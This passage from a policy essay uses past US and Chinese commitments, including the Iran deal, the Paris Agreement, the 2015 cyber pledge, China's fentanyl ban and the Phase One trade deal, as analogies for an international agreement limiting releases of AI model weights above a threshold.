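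Washington did not have to stop American firms from doing anything dangerous, but Iran would benefit fully only if foreign companies believed that sanctions relief would last, and many did not. The French bank BNP Paribas had paid the United States $8.9 billion in 2014 for violating sanctions, and several large European banks continued to avoid Iran after the deal. Secretary of State John Kerry met bankers in London in May 2016 to encourage legitimate business with Iran, but HSBC's chief legal officer replied publicly that the bank had no intention of doing new business involving the country. The French energy company Total signed a gas contract in 2017 but pulled out the next year when the United States reimposed sanctions.

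Doubts about Washington's promise reduced its value even before Washington broke it. Similarly, doubts about a release threshold would encourage investors to keep funding models above that threshold.

The Paris Agreement shows how often an American promise can change with the presidency. Barack Obama joined in September 2016 without asking the Senate, having set a target of cutting emissions 26 to 28% below 2005 levels by 2025. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined within months, and Trump left again in January 2026. These policy reversals did not breach the treaty, because it allows members to leave and the emissions target was not legally binding.

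To help meet the target, Obama's environmental agency ordered cuts in power-station emissions under an existing law. States and companies sued, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the rule before it took effect. This put Washington at risk of involuntary defection while Obama still wanted to keep his promise. The Trump administration then repealed the rule, and in 2022 the Court held that the law had never given the agency such broad power. Courts could also block a president who relied on an old export law to stop an upload of model weights.

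The power industry nevertheless reached the rule's 2030 target about a decade early, mainly because cheap gas and renewable energy had displaced coal. Its emissions are therefore weak evidence that the promise worked. Across the whole economy, emissions in 2024 were only about 20% below the 2005 level.

### The cyber-espionage pledge

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Beijing had reasons besides trust to agree, because the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the previous year and was preparing sanctions.

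The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. The pledge may have helped, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before it, and as with Article VIII, much of the change came before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure had all contributed. Some of the measured drop may also reflect hackers getting better at hiding, since a security company can count only the intrusions it finds.

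American officials soon accused China of breaking its word. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said Beijing was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, US prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from at least 45 technology companies and government agencies in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Some of the alleged hacking predated the pledge. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated and said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

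If American prosecutors were right about the ministry's role, the breach was voluntary, because state security officers answer to the leadership. But the use of hackers who were not officials made it easier for Beijing to deny responsibility. The promise's wording also made denial easier, because to prove a violation Washington had to show who was behind an intrusion, that the Chinese government knew about it, and that its purpose was commercial. Making each government responsible for every forbidden weight release from its territory would avoid some of these disputes.

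Whether or not the accusations were true, they also came during a trade war, which gave each government another reason to distrust the other's account.

### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin. For years Chinese chemists could avoid controls by slightly changing the molecule, because officials banned each variant separately. At a meeting with Trump in December 2018, Xi agreed to control the whole class, and China did so on 1 May 2019. The new controls also covered any variants invented later.

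To keep this promise, Beijing had to restrain private producers in an industry with far more companies than there are frontier AI developers. It largely succeeded. American drug officials found that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, by some accounts almost to nothing. The timing and the change in smuggling routes suggest that the ban contributed a great deal to the decline, though nobody has shown that it caused all of it.

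Fentanyl kept reaching the United States, however. Chinese suppliers sold precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to criminal groups in Mexico that produced the drug and smuggled it north. American deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022, before falling to roughly 48,000 in 2024. These figures are a poor measure of Chinese compliance because deaths also depend on American demand, treatment and policing, and on what Mexican producers do. But they show that China could keep its promise without the United States getting the result it wanted.

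China says it was the first country to control fentanyl-related substances as a class, and that the overdose crisis is an American problem with American causes. It has a fair point about the terms of its promise, which covered the drugs but not every ingredient. Many precursors also have legitimate uses, and a factory may not know what a foreign buyer will do with them. In 2024 a US congressional committee accused China of giving tax rebates to companies that exported some of these chemicals. If that is right, the shift to precursors was more than a failure of enforcement. Chinese officials rejected the accusation.

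Beijing has also used its cooperation as leverage. It suspended counter-narcotics talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed cooperation after Xi met Biden in November 2023. It placed controls on three more precursors in September 2024 and, after the 2025 trade truce, restricted exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to North America. Each step seems to have depended partly on the wider relationship. But the 2019 ban stayed in force throughout, which suggests that a domestic rule may remain in force even when a dispute halts talks.

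### Phase One and the trade truce

In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought $288.8 billion of the goods and services covered by the deal, or 57% of the $502.4 billion it had committed to buy. This was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. China bought 83% of the farm goods it had promised to buy but only 37% of the energy.

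Beijing says it carried out its obligations despite the pandemic and blames American sanctions and export controls for damaging trade. The pandemic was a real obstacle because it kept Chinese tourists and students from travelling normally. Boeing's best-selling aircraft had also been grounded since 2019, and the targets were implausible from the start. But China's state-owned companies could probably have bought more American oil and gas if the leadership had insisted. The breach therefore looks partly voluntary, though nobody can say exactly how much of the shortfall China chose.

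Phase One also shows that setting an exact target does not settle who is responsible for missing it. Washington could measure the shortfall to within a few billion dollars, but it did not open a formal investigation of China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

That investigation opened days before Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. An earlier truce, made in Geneva in May 2025, was soon followed by complaints that Beijing was slow to license rare earth exports and that Washington had introduced new restrictions on chips and chip-design software. In September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. Washington presented this as closing a loophole, but Beijing saw it as a hostile escalation and announced sweeping new controls on rare earths on 9 October. Trump then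 threatened an additional 100% tariff.

At Busan on 30 October, Beijing suspended its October rare earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended the ownership rule for the same period. Washington also cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%, and each side suspended special port fees on the other's ships. According to the White House, China would buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. The main suspensions took effect within two weeks. In January 2026 Bessent said that China had completed the first soybean purchase.

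The truce did not stop new disputes. Beijing tightened its controls on drone-related goods in August 2026, and Washington began to require licences for rented chips in November. Neither measure was among those the two governments had agreed to suspend at Busan, so each could say it was following the deal as written. They also kept talking, and Xi's state visit to Washington went ahead in September.

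In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to impose tariffs under the emergency law he had used. The ruling ended the fentanyl tariff, a penalty that Washington had hoped to use as leverage over Beijing. A threat to punish a forbidden weight release would need a firmer legal basis.

The truce has lasted longer than the one made in Geneva, probably because both governments can hurt each other quickly with controls on rare earths and chips, and then suspend them. If one side restores a control, the other can respond within days, and both can suspend them again after another meeting.

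### Which cases resemble a release threshold

China's promise on fentanyl is the closest match for restraining private producers, and Beijing should find a few AI developers easier to watch than a whole chemical industry. But border officials can seize fentanyl shipments, and an imperfect ban works better on fentanyl than on models. Stopping 95 out of 100 equal shipments cuts the supply by 95%, while stopping 19 out of 20 dangerous models still leaves the twentieth available to everyone.

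The cyber pledge is a closer parallel to a weights agreement on irreversibility, since a company cannot get its secrets back once a rival has learned them. It differs in that state security officers can break it themselves, while a weights agreement would depend mainly on commercial developers. For Washington, the suspended power-station rule is the best parallel for involuntary defection, and the Iran deal for voluntary defection. Phase One and the trade truce are less similar because a buyer can make up a missed purchase later and a government can lift a tariff.

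The two governments' promises also tend to fail in different ways. The United States openly left the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement after a change of president, so its partners knew immediately that it had ended its commitments. China has more often said that a promise remains in force while disputing what it covers or whether anyone has broken it. A narrow interpretation can go unnoticed for longer than an open withdrawal, but it may preserve some useful restraint, as the fentanyl ban did.

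Negotiators could learn from the precursor problem when they define a forbidden release. A developer might publish a model just below the threshold and separately release the training data or instructions users would need to push it above. A rule that covered only finished weights would allow this. Negotiators should therefore require testers to consider what users could readily build from everything the developer had published, including earlier models.
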